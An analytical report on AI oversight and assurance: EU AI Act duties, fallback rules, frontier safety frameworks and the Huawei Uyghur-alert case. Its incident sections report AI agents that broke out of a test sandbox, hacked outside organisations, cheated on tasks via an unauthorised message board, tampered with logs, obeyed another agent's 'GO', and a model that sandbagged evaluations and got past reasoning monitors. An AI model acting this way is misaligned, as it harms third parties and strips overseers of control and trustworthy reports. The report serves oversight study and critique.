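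Whether overseers use their authority to override a system depends partly on their incentives. The EU Policy Lab (2025), a unit of the European Commission, reports an experiment in which human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. They were as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one designed to be fair. In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness and had little guidance on when to override a recommendation. They had full authority to reject the recommendations, and an overseer whose manager counts files processed per hour may likewise have that authority but not use it.

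### Huawei's fallback to fixed rules

Given how people perform, it is reasonable to want some protection that does not depend on them. Huawei recommends one in which a system "reverts to rule-based conventional technology to make decisions" when its certainty is below a threshold. The model gives each answer a certainty score, and if the score is too low, the system discards the answer and applies rules written in advance.

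A hypothetical system makes 1,000 decisions a day. On 800 of them, its certainty is above the threshold and it gets 2% wrong, which makes 16 errors. The other 200 go to the fixed rules, which are cruder and get 10% wrong, adding 20 errors for a total of 36. If the rules would also get 10% wrong on the first 800, using them for every decision would produce 100 errors, so the combination is better.

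Now suppose the data changes because a hospital buys a new scanner or a bank starts lending in another country. The model's error rate on the 800 decisions rises to 20%, but its certainty scores stay high. Because only a low score triggers the fallback, it is not used for any of the model's 160 errors. With the 20 errors from the rules, the total is 180, whereas the rules alone would still have made 100.

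| | Errors among the 800 confident decisions | Errors among the 200 that fall back | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar data | 16 | 20 | 36 |
| Unfamiliar data, certainty still high | 160 | 20 | 180 |
| Fixed rules for all 1,000 | 80 | 20 | 100 |

This worry is realistic because neural networks can be very confident about inputs unlike anything in their training data. The remedy is a check that does not use the model's own score. Someone who reviewed 50 of the confident decisions each day could expect to find about one error in normal conditions and about ten after the change. This check relies on human review, with all the problems described above, though reviewers are less prone to automation bias if they work out their own answer before seeing the model's.

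Falling back on fixed rules also suits some systems better than others. A credit scorer can use a table of income limits, but fixed rules cannot finish a half-written computer program. The nearest equivalent for an agent is to stop and ask a person how to proceed.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14, the Act's provision on human oversight, covers the same high-risk systems as Article 15, on the same timetable. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The oversight measures must match the system's risk, autonomy and setting. The provider builds them into the system or specifies them for the deployer to carry out.

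The article then lists what the design must enable the overseer to do, as far as "appropriate and proportionate":

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and detect anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt

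When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Together these provisions cover most of what an overseer needs, and they go well beyond Huawei's objective. The main omission is a requirement that overseers have enough time. A deployer could give one trained employee a stop button and 2,000 decisions a day to review, and a regulator would have to argue that this was not "effective" oversight or adequate "support". The duty on automation bias is also weak, because it requires only that the design help people stay aware of the bias, and training did not protect the physicians in Pakistan from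 it. Article 14 sets no minimum for the share of errors an overseer must catch, and does not expressly require the provider to measure that share.

Human oversight can be justified even where people catch few errors. *Better together*, an article on oversight and fairness under the Act, points out that the EU's Court of Justice has linked fairness to human intervention in automated decisions. The article also treats accountability and empathy as parts of fairness. Someone refused a loan can argue with a bank employee, who can consider circumstances not covered by any form. I see no reason to dismiss this benefit, but it depends on the employee being able to change the result.

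The list fits classifiers better than agents. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* observes that the usual models of oversight are based on a classifier that gives its output to a human. A doctor can disregard a classifier's diagnosis, but overriding an agent's output may come too late if the agent has already sent an email or deleted a file. The stop button and limits on what the agent may do therefore matter more.

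### Loss of control in frontier law

Rules for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, are aimed at developers. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models lists loss of control, roughly the opposite of controllability, among the risks that signatories must always assess. It means that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, for example because the model deceives them, resists changes to its goals or copies itself. The code treats this as a risk to assess and reduce, but does not prescribe a shutdown mechanism or how quickly one must work.

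California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 addresses loss of control in two places. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading the control of its developer or user, but only if a single incident could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage. The act also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, which include loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. They also include a model using deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. These thresholds are high, and events in the summer of 2026 showed that a lot can happen without meeting them.

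### OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026

*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026) is OpenAI's fullest account for general readers of what its agents did during internal tests of hacking ability. The agents escaped an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained some private data. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, running with reduced safeguards. OpenAI first described these events as "an unprecedented cyber incident", according to FBC News' *OpenAI AI agent escapes test, hacks Hugging Face platform* (2026).

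The agents were mainly trying to cheat. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and agents stuck on such tasks looked for answers elsewhere. They shared what they found on a message board they had set up without permission. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimates that about 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July. He investigated the incident with two staff members of the evaluation organisation METR. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) state in the full report of the same title that they spent six days at OpenAI's premises.

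Human control failed even though OpenAI had people with the authority to stop the tests throughout. An OpenAI team saw warning signs in late May, including message board activity and forbidden internet access. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded an internal service, the security team opened an incident and later rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the board. The leaders of that response were not the people who had seen the earlier signs and did not know about them, and the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents had a new board, and by 11 July they were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July.

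OpenAI's automated monitors, which read the agents' written reasoning, did not run on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The estimate is plausible, but OpenAI made it after the breach, which had given the company reason to improve its monitoring.

One agent also acted on an instruction from another agent that had no authority to give it. The first agent had paused after writing in its reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure. The second then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. No human had given the order. Other agents refused to take part.

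OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". It has since set clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is an improvement because it makes stopping the default, and an auditor could check compliance against the alert log. Thirty minutes may still be long for agents that work much faster than people, and the period starts only when a monitor raises an alert. OpenAI eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic in severe cases.

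### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to search 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) reports that three models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration at a testing partner meant that they did have access. By the time of publication, Anthropic had made contact with two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

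Anthropic initially saw this as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, and thought the models had mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. It revised that view on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which also disclosed a fourth incident that the first search had missed.

| Model | What happened | How the model treated the signs that its target was real |
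|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet investigated this in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company that shared a name with the fictional target | Recognised the company as real, assumed it was part of the exercise and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Released harmful software that 15 outside systems ran, then entered a security company's systems | Repeatedly described its environment as simulated, against considerable evidence |
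| Internal research model | Broke into an outside company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness, and concedes that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed from what they wrote. Its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original record with stronger hints that the environment was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model continued the attack in most reruns, so its original decision to stop, which the July account had presented as encouraging, may have been luck.

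Anthropic tested whether newer monitors that review a model's reasoning after the event would have caught the incidents. They missed the one with Mythos 5 because they too accepted the model's argument that nothing was real. A separate monitor that blocks actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a monitor of this kind that blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. Anthropic acknowledges in the same post that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct automated warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, so a person who receives an alert may still dismiss it wrongly.

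Article 14 would not have applied to any of this, because the companies were testing general-purpose models internally, not supplying a high-risk system to a deployer. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Commission is preparing formal investigations under other parts of the Act. On the published facts, California's loss-of-control category would not apply either, since neither company reported a death or injury. Its deception category could more plausibly apply to OpenAI, because Greenblatt reports that agents tried to tamper with logs to get away with cheating, whereas Anthropic found no attempt by its models to conceal their actions.

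## Deployment assurance: keeping use lawful and within its purpose

A system that withstands attacks and stops on command can still do harm if the people in charge of it use it illegally or for a job it does not suit. Deployment assurance addresses this risk. It has four parts: lawful use, use that matches the supplier's stated purpose, steps against misuse, and evidence of the other three. Huawei's definition does not include evidence, despite the word "assurance" in the objective's name. The closest requirement, under the separate objective of transparency and traceability, is for records that make a system's judgements "demonstrable and accountable".

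A use can be within a tool's stated purpose without being lawful, and vice versa. An employer that uses a CV-ranking tool to filter out everyone over fifty is using it for its stated purpose, ranking applicants, but is almost certainly breaking EU discrimination law. A tennis club that uses the same tool to pick committee volunteers probably breaks no law, but nobody has tested the tool for that purpose. Misuse of a helpful product can also harm people its maker never had in mind. Huawei gives the example of software that creates a realistic voice for people who have difficulty speaking, which fraudsters can use to imitate somebody on the phone.

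The EU AI Act gives "misuse" a different meaning. It defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the system's intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act as amended in July 2026. The tennis club's harmless experiment could count as misuse under this definition, while the employer's illegal filter might not, because the tool is intended for ranking applicants. A company that promises to prevent misuse therefore needs to specify whether it means harmful use or any use outside the instructions.

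Assurance is the evidence that lets an outsider believe a system is compliant or safe, including test results, logs and records of who approved what. A hiring tool is compliant if its supplier has met every rule that applies to it, and safe if it does no unacceptable harm in practice, such as turning good applicants away because of their background. A tool may treat every applicant well even if nobody can prove it, and may treat some badly even if its supplier has a full set of signed forms.

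### How companies control use

Control starts with a review of each proposed use before the company sells or deploys the system. Staff record who will use the system, on whom, for which decisions, and what happens if it is wrong. A reviewer then approves the use, sets conditions or refuses. The two-officer approval that Huawei requires for HiAI is one such review. But Huawei describes it as part of "privacy protection decision-making", so the officers could approve a system that protects data well without asking whether it suits its purpose.

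A usage policy turns the results of such reviews into rules for customers. It lists the uses the supplier forbids or allows only under certain conditions, and it can forbid legal uses. As Dou and Harwell report in *Huawei worked on several surveillance systems promoted to identify ethnicity, documents show* (2020), Microsoft, Amazon and IBM barred police from using their facial recognition technology that year, after nationwide US protests against police abuse.

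The supplier makes the policy binding by writing it into the customer contract. A careful contract also requires the customer to pass the same terms on to its own customers, answer questions about its use, and accept suspension if it breaks the rules. Normally only the parties can enforce a contract, so a job applicant rejected by an employer that used a tool in a forbidden way usually has no claim under the contract. The policy may therefore go unenforced if the supplier would rather keep the customer.

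A supplier can limit access without anyone going to court. It can check the identity of new customers, require separate permission for sensitive functions, cap the number of requests, or filter out some requests automatically. The most reliable limit is to leave a dangerous function out of the product.

After release, the supplier can monitor use. Typically, software flags suspicious requests, staff review the flagged accounts, and a complaints channel picks up problems the software misses. Huawei says it regularly collects users' views on security, privacy and the trustworthiness of AI decisions, and adjusts its products in response. But much misuse consists of ordinary requests, such as "Rank these twenty CVs", which look the same whether the employer sending them follows the law or ignores it.

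If the supplier finds a problem through monitoring, it can warn the customer, suspend the account, disable a function or take the product off the market. The Act distinguishes between withdrawal, which stops further supply, and recall, which gets existing copies back or puts them out of use. A supplier that promises only withdrawal may leave every copy already sold running.

### What a supplier can see and stop

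Most of these measures depend on the model running on the supplier's own servers. The supplier has much less control if customers run the model themselves, and almost none once it has published the weights.

| Where the model runs | What the supplier can see | What the supplier can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's servers | Requests and replies, unless a contract or privacy law limits this | Single requests, accounts or the whole service |
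| Customer's machines | Whatever the customer sends back, such as error reports | Updates and support; also the system itself, if it needs a licence key that the supplier can cancel |
| Anywhere, from public weights | Public reports and perhaps download counts | Future releases, but not existing copies |

Customers often have good reasons to run a model themselves. A hospital may do so to keep patient records away from the supplier, but this also prevents the supplier from noticing misuse. Remote attestation can help a little by confirming that the customer is running the approved software, but it cannot show what the customer is using the software for.

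Once a supplier publishes a model's weights, it loses almost all influence over how the model is used. Anyone with the skill can train the model further to remove its refusals. The licence may still forbid harmful uses, but the supplier has to learn of a breach and find the person responsible before it can act. A promise to "prevent misuse" of such a model can therefore cover little more than the supplier's work before release: testing the model, training it to refuse harmful requests, and deciding whether to publish it.

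The Act partly accounts for these limits. It requires providers and deployers of high-risk systems to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control". When a tool runs on an employer's machines, the employer may have the only logs, in which case the supplier cannot give them to a regulator.

### Intended purpose: an invented hiring tool

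Suppose a software firm sells a supermarket chain in the EU a tool that reads and ranks job applications. The firm is the provider and the supermarket is the deployer. The tool runs on the supermarket's own computers.

The firm's duties depend on the tool's intended purpose. Osborne Clarke's text of the Act defines this as the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as specified in the instructions, technical documentation, and sales materials and statements. If the instructions tell recruiters to read every application before rejecting anyone, but the brochure promises to cut their reading by 90%, the firm has described two different uses, and the supermarket will probably remember the one in the brochure.

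The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, address this kind of conflict. According to a summary by the law firm Gowling WLG, a provider must describe the intended purpose consistently across all its materials. Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, concludes that a disclaimer excluding high-risk uses "does not survive product positioning that invites them". Secure Privacy has a commercial interest in making the rules sound strict, but its conclusion fits the statutory definition, which covers sales materials as well as instructions.

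The tool is clearly high-risk, because the Act's list of sensitive uses includes systems intended to filter job applications and evaluate candidates. The Act exempts systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they do a narrow procedural or preparatory task. The provider decides for itself whether its system qualifies, but it must document its reasoning and register the system. A program that only converted CVs into one file format might qualify, but the exemption never covers profiling, which includes automated assessment of a person's likely performance at work. The tool is high-risk even if a recruiter makes the final decision, because human involvement does not affect the classification under the draft guidelines, according to a summary on the legal site Mondaq.

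### Article 9: managing the risks

Article 9 requires the firm to run a risk management process for as long as the tool exists. The firm must identify the known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when customers use the tool as intended, and estimate how serious those risks are under both intended use and foreseeable misuse. It must also add any risks that later appear in data from actual use, and adopt measures against the risks it has found.

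One risk is that the model ranks people with career breaks too low, perhaps because past recruiters did. Busy recruiters might also read only the top ten applications, which is a foreseeable misuse. The firm must first remove or reduce such risks through design, as far as technically feasible. It must then add controls for the risks it cannot eliminate, and give the supermarket information and, where appropriate, training. So a warning in the manual is not enough if the firm could have fixed the model.

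The firm must also test the tool against metrics and thresholds that it set beforehand. For example, it might require that applicants with a career break reach the shortlist at least 90% as often as equally qualified applicants without one. Setting the threshold first prevents the firm from choosing a flattering one after seeing the results. The Act does not set the number. It requires only that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable", and does not specify who makes that judgement. In practice the firm will make it, though a regulator may later disagree.

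The article is less clear about misuse. It requires the provider to evaluate the risks of foreseeable misuse, but its step on adopting measures covers only the risks of intended use. A later paragraph on choosing measures covers all the risks the provider has identified and evaluated, so a regulator would probably expect the firm to address the risk of recruiters stopping at the tenth application.

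### Article 43: who assesses the system

Before selling the tool, the firm must complete a conformity assessment, the procedure that shows a product meets the legal requirements. Article 43 lets many providers do this themselves.

| Type of high-risk system | Who carries out the assessment |
|---|---|
| Biometrics, such as remote face recognition | The provider may do it alone if it has fully applied harmonised standards or, where available, the Commission's common specifications; otherwise an outside "notified body" |
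| Critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, justice and elections | The provider |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the law on that product specifies, often a notified body |

The hiring tool is in the second row, so no outsider has to examine it before it goes on sale. The firm checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, examines its technical documentation to see whether the tool complies, and confirms that its development process and monitoring match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity under its "sole responsibility", attaches the CE mark, which shows compliance with EU law, and registers the tool in an EU database.

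There are reasonable arguments for letting providers assess their own systems. They know the systems best, and there may not be enough qualified notified bodies to examine every hiring and credit tool in Europe. Under the Act, the Commission can extend outside assessment to more systems, but it must consider those bodies' capacity. However, a provider has an interest in passing its own tool. The maker of a face recognition system may self-assess only if it has standards or specifications to follow, while the provider of a hiring tool may do so without either, using its own reading of words such as "appropriate".

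A regulator can still check later, because the firm must keep its documentation for ten years and demonstrate compliance on request. A substantial modification to the tool requires a new assessment. An outside auditor could add another check, but the Act does not require the firm to hire one.

### Article 26: what the employer owes

The supermarket has duties of its own, which the European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out. Apart from assigning competent people to oversee the tool, it must:

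- take measures to ensure that it uses the tool according to the instructions
- make sure that the data it feeds in is relevant and sufficiently representative, as far as it controls that data
- inform affected workers and their representatives before using the tool at the workplace
- tell applicants that it is using the tool to help decide on their applications
- monitor the tool, and keep the logs under its control

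If the supermarket has reason to think that the tool presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must inform the firm or its distributor and the authorities, and stop using the tool. An adviser writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, repeatedly finds deployers dismissing such duties as "the vendor's job". The adviser's test is whether an organisation can show evidence of how it uses, monitors and logs each system. This is a good practical test of deployment assurance, because an organisation with only a policy document would fail it.

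A supermarket that uses an AI tool to hire staff does not have to assess the tool's effect on fundamental rights before first use. Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires this assessment mainly from public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and users of certain credit and insurance systems. A city council that used the same tool to hire clerks would have to do the assessment, although the risk to applicants is much the same.

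A change of use can alter a company's duties. Suppose the supermarket starts using the tool to choose which employees to dismiss. If it has not altered the tool, it probably remains a deployer and breaches its duty to follow the instructions. Retraining the tool on staff appraisals would probably be a substantial modification, making the supermarket the provider of the modified tool, with all of a provider's duties, including the conformity assessment.

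### Article 72: monitoring after sale

Article 72 requires the supplier to collect and analyse data on the tool's performance throughout its life. A single employer would often miss a problem that the supplier could find by combining data from many customers.

Suppose 25% of applicants normally reach the shortlist. The supermarket receives 20 applications from people with career breaks and would expect to shortlist 5, but the tool selects 3. Chance alone would produce 3 or fewer about 23% of the time, so the supermarket has little reason to worry. Now suppose the same thing happens at 40 employers. Together they have 800 such applicants and would expect to shortlist about 200, but the tool selects only 120. That shortfall is more than six standard deviations, which chance would almost never produce.

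The firm can do this calculation only if it has the data, but the tool runs on its customers' machines. Article 72 refers to data that "may be provided by deployers" or come from other sources, and Article 26 requires deployers to inform providers "where relevant". Neither clearly obliges the supermarket to send regular figures on whom it shortlists, so a sensible firm would require them in the sales contract. The Commission has until 2 September 2027, three months before the duties for hiring tools start, to issue guidance with a template for monitoring plans. Early providers may therefore have to write their plans without it.

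If the figures show illegal discrimination, the firm will probably have a "serious incident" to report, because the term includes breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights. It must report the incident no later than 15 days after it or the deployer becomes aware of it. It must also investigate and either bring the tool into conformity or withdraw, disable or recall it. The firm may need the supermarket's help to disable the tool on the supermarket's machines.

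### A model with no single purpose

All these duties depend on a stated purpose, but a general-purpose chatbot has no single purpose. According to Gowling WLG, the draft guidelines require providers of such systems to describe their various uses. If an employer uses a chatbot to rank job applicants and the provider has not offered it for hiring, the employer may have changed the chatbot's intended purpose to a high-risk one. Under Article 25, the employer then becomes the provider and is responsible for a conformity assessment. A manager could cause this unknowingly by pasting twenty CVs into a chatbot and asking for the best five.

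The original supplier must normally give the new provider documentation, information about known weaknesses and access for testing. It has no such duty if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A usage policy that forbids using the system for hiring decisions therefore protects the supplier, but it protects applicants only if the supplier enforces it. An employer who ignores the policy still has the legal duties, but has less of the information needed to meet them.

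A software firm that openly builds a hiring product on another company's model is in a better position, because the two companies must agree in writing on the information and technical access the firm needs. This duty still applies when a general-purpose model is published under an open licence, although other components published that way are exempt.

### Internal use before release

The high-risk rules apply even when a company uses a system only internally, because "putting into service" includes a provider's own use in the EU for the system's intended purpose. If the supermarket had built the ranking tool for its own recruiters and never sold it, it would have the duties of both provider and deployer.

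However, the Act does not cover research, testing or development before a system reaches the market or enters service, except for testing in real-world conditions. It is not always clear whether internal use counts as testing. Engineers who write code every day with an unreleased model are arguably doing ordinary work, but programming is not on the list of high-risk uses, so the duties described here would not apply in either case. California's law on frontier models goes further because its definition of catastrophic risk covers a developer's own "use" of a model, as Fine notes in *CA's SB 53, EU AI Act are both governance frameworks*.

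The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 exposed a weakness in the concept of deployment assurance. They had no customer, usage policy or instructions for use, and they harmed people outside the company. A company that wants deployment assurance to cover such cases has to review its own tests as it would a customer's proposed use, asking what the system could reach and whom it could harm.

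### The 2020 face recognition reports

In December 2020, the surveillance research organisation IPVM published *Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms* (2020), which revealed a test report that IPVM had found on Huawei's European website, marked confidential and dated 8 January 2018. Huawei supplied the cameras, servers and cloud platform, and Megvii, a Chinese face recognition company, supplied the software. Huawei verified dozens of "basic functions", including a "Uyghur alert", which Megvii's software "passed". The software also passed a test of whether it could determine ethnicity. The Washington Post's *Huawei tested AI software that could recognize Uighur minorities and alert police* (2020) describes a system that could scan a crowd and automatically alert the authorities when it detected a Uyghur.

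The Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim minority in the Xinjiang region. Dou and Harwell cite United Nations estimates that China had detained more than a million Uyghurs and members of other minorities in what the government called training camps.

Huawei told IPVM that the report was "simply a test" with no real-world application, that the company supplied only general-purpose products, and that it complied with the law wherever it operated. Its French branch added that it was not involved in the application layers that determine how customers use the technology. Huawei later stated that it did not develop or sell systems that identify people by ethnic group. Megvii denied designing its products to target ethnic groups. Huawei also told the press that the report's language was "completely unacceptable" and, according to Dou and Harwell, that a subcontractor had approved it by "mistake".

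The test report does not show that anyone used the Uyghur alert. But Dou and Harwell found that marketing material for products Huawei had made with four other companies also advertised ethnicity features. Documents on Huawei's website described a face recognition system that police used in Xinjiang's capital. After the reporters asked for comment, the number of joint products on the site fell from more than 2,000 to 38. A subcontractor's error might explain one test report, but it does not explain the other products.

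The case is a hard test of Huawei's definition of deployment objective assurance. IPVM itself notes that the software was legal in China, and the Chinese foreign ministry described the country's use of face recognition as lawful and not aimed at any ethnic group. A Uyghur alert would also fit the system's "deployment purposes" if the police had asked for one. If lawfulness means only what local law permits, the system could meet the definition's requirements on both lawfulness and purpose. It fails the definition's fairness requirement, which Huawei describes elsewhere in the white paper as avoiding "bias, discrimination, and insult".

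The narrow reading of "lawful" is defensible because a supplier can look up local law, whereas people disagree about what is harmful, and a server maker cannot judge every program that runs on its machines. But the narrow reading makes the same promise mean different things in different places. In the EU, for example, a system intended to sort people by ethnicity from their faces is at least high-risk. Huawei's French branch also said the company strictly respected the UN's principles on business and human rights. Under those principles, companies should respect human rights even where national law requires less, so local legality was not enough by a standard Huawei itself invoked.

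Huawei also could not argue that it had no view of what its customer was doing, because "Uyghur alert" was on a list of functions it had tested. It could see this without monitoring anyone's machines. The test took place 20 months before Huawei published its objectives, so it did not breach them at the time. But the test report was still on Huawei's website more than a year after the objectives came out, when a review of proposed uses should have caught it.

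## How companies' frontier safety frameworks decide on release

Reviewing each customer's proposed use is of little help if a model is too dangerous to give to any customer. Developers of frontier models therefore also have to decide whether to release a model at all, and many of them describe in a frontier safety framework how they will do it. The terms differ between companies, but the procedure is much the same:

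1. The company names a capability that could lead to severe harm, such as help with cyberattacks.
2. It sets a threshold, a description of how capable a model must be to need extra protection.
3. It tests the model during development and before release.
4. If the model reaches the threshold, the company applies safeguards, such as filters, limits on who may use the model, and stronger security for its weights.
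5. Somebody in the company decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.
6. The company reviews the decision when the model or the evidence changes, and usually reviews the framework itself every year.

Testers use exercises to judge whether a model has reached a threshold for cyberattacks, because testing this directly would mean letting it attack a real power grid. They then have to estimate how the scores relate to real attacks. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, deals with this by setting an "alert threshold" below the level the company considers dangerous. Suppose Google's engineers expect a model capable of serious attacks to solve about 80% of a set of hacking exercises. They might set the alert at 60%, because models may improve before the next full test. A model that solved 65% would then get a closer review. Google may respond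 with new safeguards, but if it judges that the model is still far from the dangerous level, it may raise the alert threshold instead. This is sensible if the exercises prove easier than real attacks, but a high score therefore does not block a release by itself.

A low score can also mislead, because testers who give a model poor tools or too little time will underestimate it, and criminals may try harder than the testers did. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. OpenAI has also treated models as over a threshold because it could not rule out that they were.

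Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards. When a model reaches one of Google's critical levels, staff must support their assessment of this risk with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. The frameworks give much more detail on how staff should assess residual risk than on how much of it is acceptable.

### GPT-6 Astra: from test results to release

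In the summer of 2026, OpenAI took a model through the full cybersecurity procedure in its voluntary *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The framework has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal.

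On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only High. OpenAI restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, strengthened the protection of its weights, and paused internal work that used the model but did not yet meet the new security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required the slowdown.

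OpenAI then tested Astra further. It scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks for known flaws. Because those flaws might have appeared in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did much better than Sol and also found and exploited two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it built an attack that ran commands on a computer as soon as the browser opened a file, and it gained full administrator rights on a hardened operating system. OpenAI declared Astra Critical on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026), making it the first model to reach that level.

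The safeguards had to cover both malicious users and a model that exceeds its instructions. To guard against misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests, added automatic filters, and at first limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in jailbreak tests for cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol. To guard against unauthorised actions, OpenAI added monitors that read the model's reasoning and can stop the model. It also gave both models very hard tasks with tempting targets nearby, because the break-in at Hugging Face had begun with agents stuck on such tasks. Sol, without its usual safeguards, pursued the targets in 56% of tests, while Astra did so in none.

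OpenAI concluded that these measures "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" and released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. The framework had some effect, since OpenAI delayed a major product and accepted that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

The threshold was also definite enough for an outsider to see that the test results fit the definition of Critical, although a browser and an operating system are not quite "many" systems. OpenAI has not published a similar threshold for the safeguards, such as a minimum refusal rate for releasing Astra, so nobody outside can say whether 91.5% was a comfortable pass or a narrow one. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 edition, had already objected that the sections on safeguards generally set no level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". The timing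 raises a similar doubt, because OpenAI announced that the safeguards were sufficient while a new round of attacks on them was still under way.

Monitoring of the model's reasoning, one of the safeguards, had also become less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, acknowledges that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. When testers told it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection, and it sometimes got past the monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI weighed this against Astra's better behaviour in ordinary tests, which is a reasonable argument for release. But the next release decision will also depend on evaluations, which are less informative when a model can hide its abilities.

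It is harder to say whether OpenAI kept its promise to pause. At the Critical level, the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident. It then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls and held back some larger training runs, restarting the main one on 28 August. This complies with the framework if OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards before it resumed, but the company has not published when it considered them specified.

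### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI (2026) announced its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May as a separate document from its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI wrote it to meet the "baseline legal requirements" of frontier AI laws, including California's, and it also serves as the public summary of the company's framework under the EU code of practice. The Preparedness Framework remains "the foundation" of OpenAI's approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. Keeping the two separate lets OpenAI develop the Preparedness Framework more freely than the text it wrote for regulators.

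The voluntary framework goes further than the legal one in some respects, but it omits some risks that the legal one covers. The voluntary framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. The legal framework covers cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signatories of the EU code must always assess the legal framework's four risks.

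Legal pressure led OpenAI to restore manipulation as a risk category, though in a weak form. The first Preparedness Framework had a category for persuasion, which OpenAI removed in April 2025, as Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this argument "entirely unpersuasive". Thirteen months later, OpenAI included manipulation in the document it wrote for regulators. That document sets capability tiers for the other three risks but none for manipulation, which OpenAI prefers to address mainly through monitoring after release. Without a threshold, it is hard to see how a test result on manipulation could hold a model back.

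The two documents are very similar on cyberattacks. The highest tier in the Frontier Governance Framework has almost the same wording as the voluntary framework's Critical threshold, so a model like Astra should reach both, but the consequences differ. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, which is the legal one, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose residual risk is unacceptable unless it adds enough protection. This framework does not repeat the voluntary one's promise to halt development, and it covers internal use only "in some cases". A regulator who wanted OpenAI to stop training a dangerous model would find the clearest promise in the voluntary framework, but could point out that OpenAI describes its practices through both documents "together".

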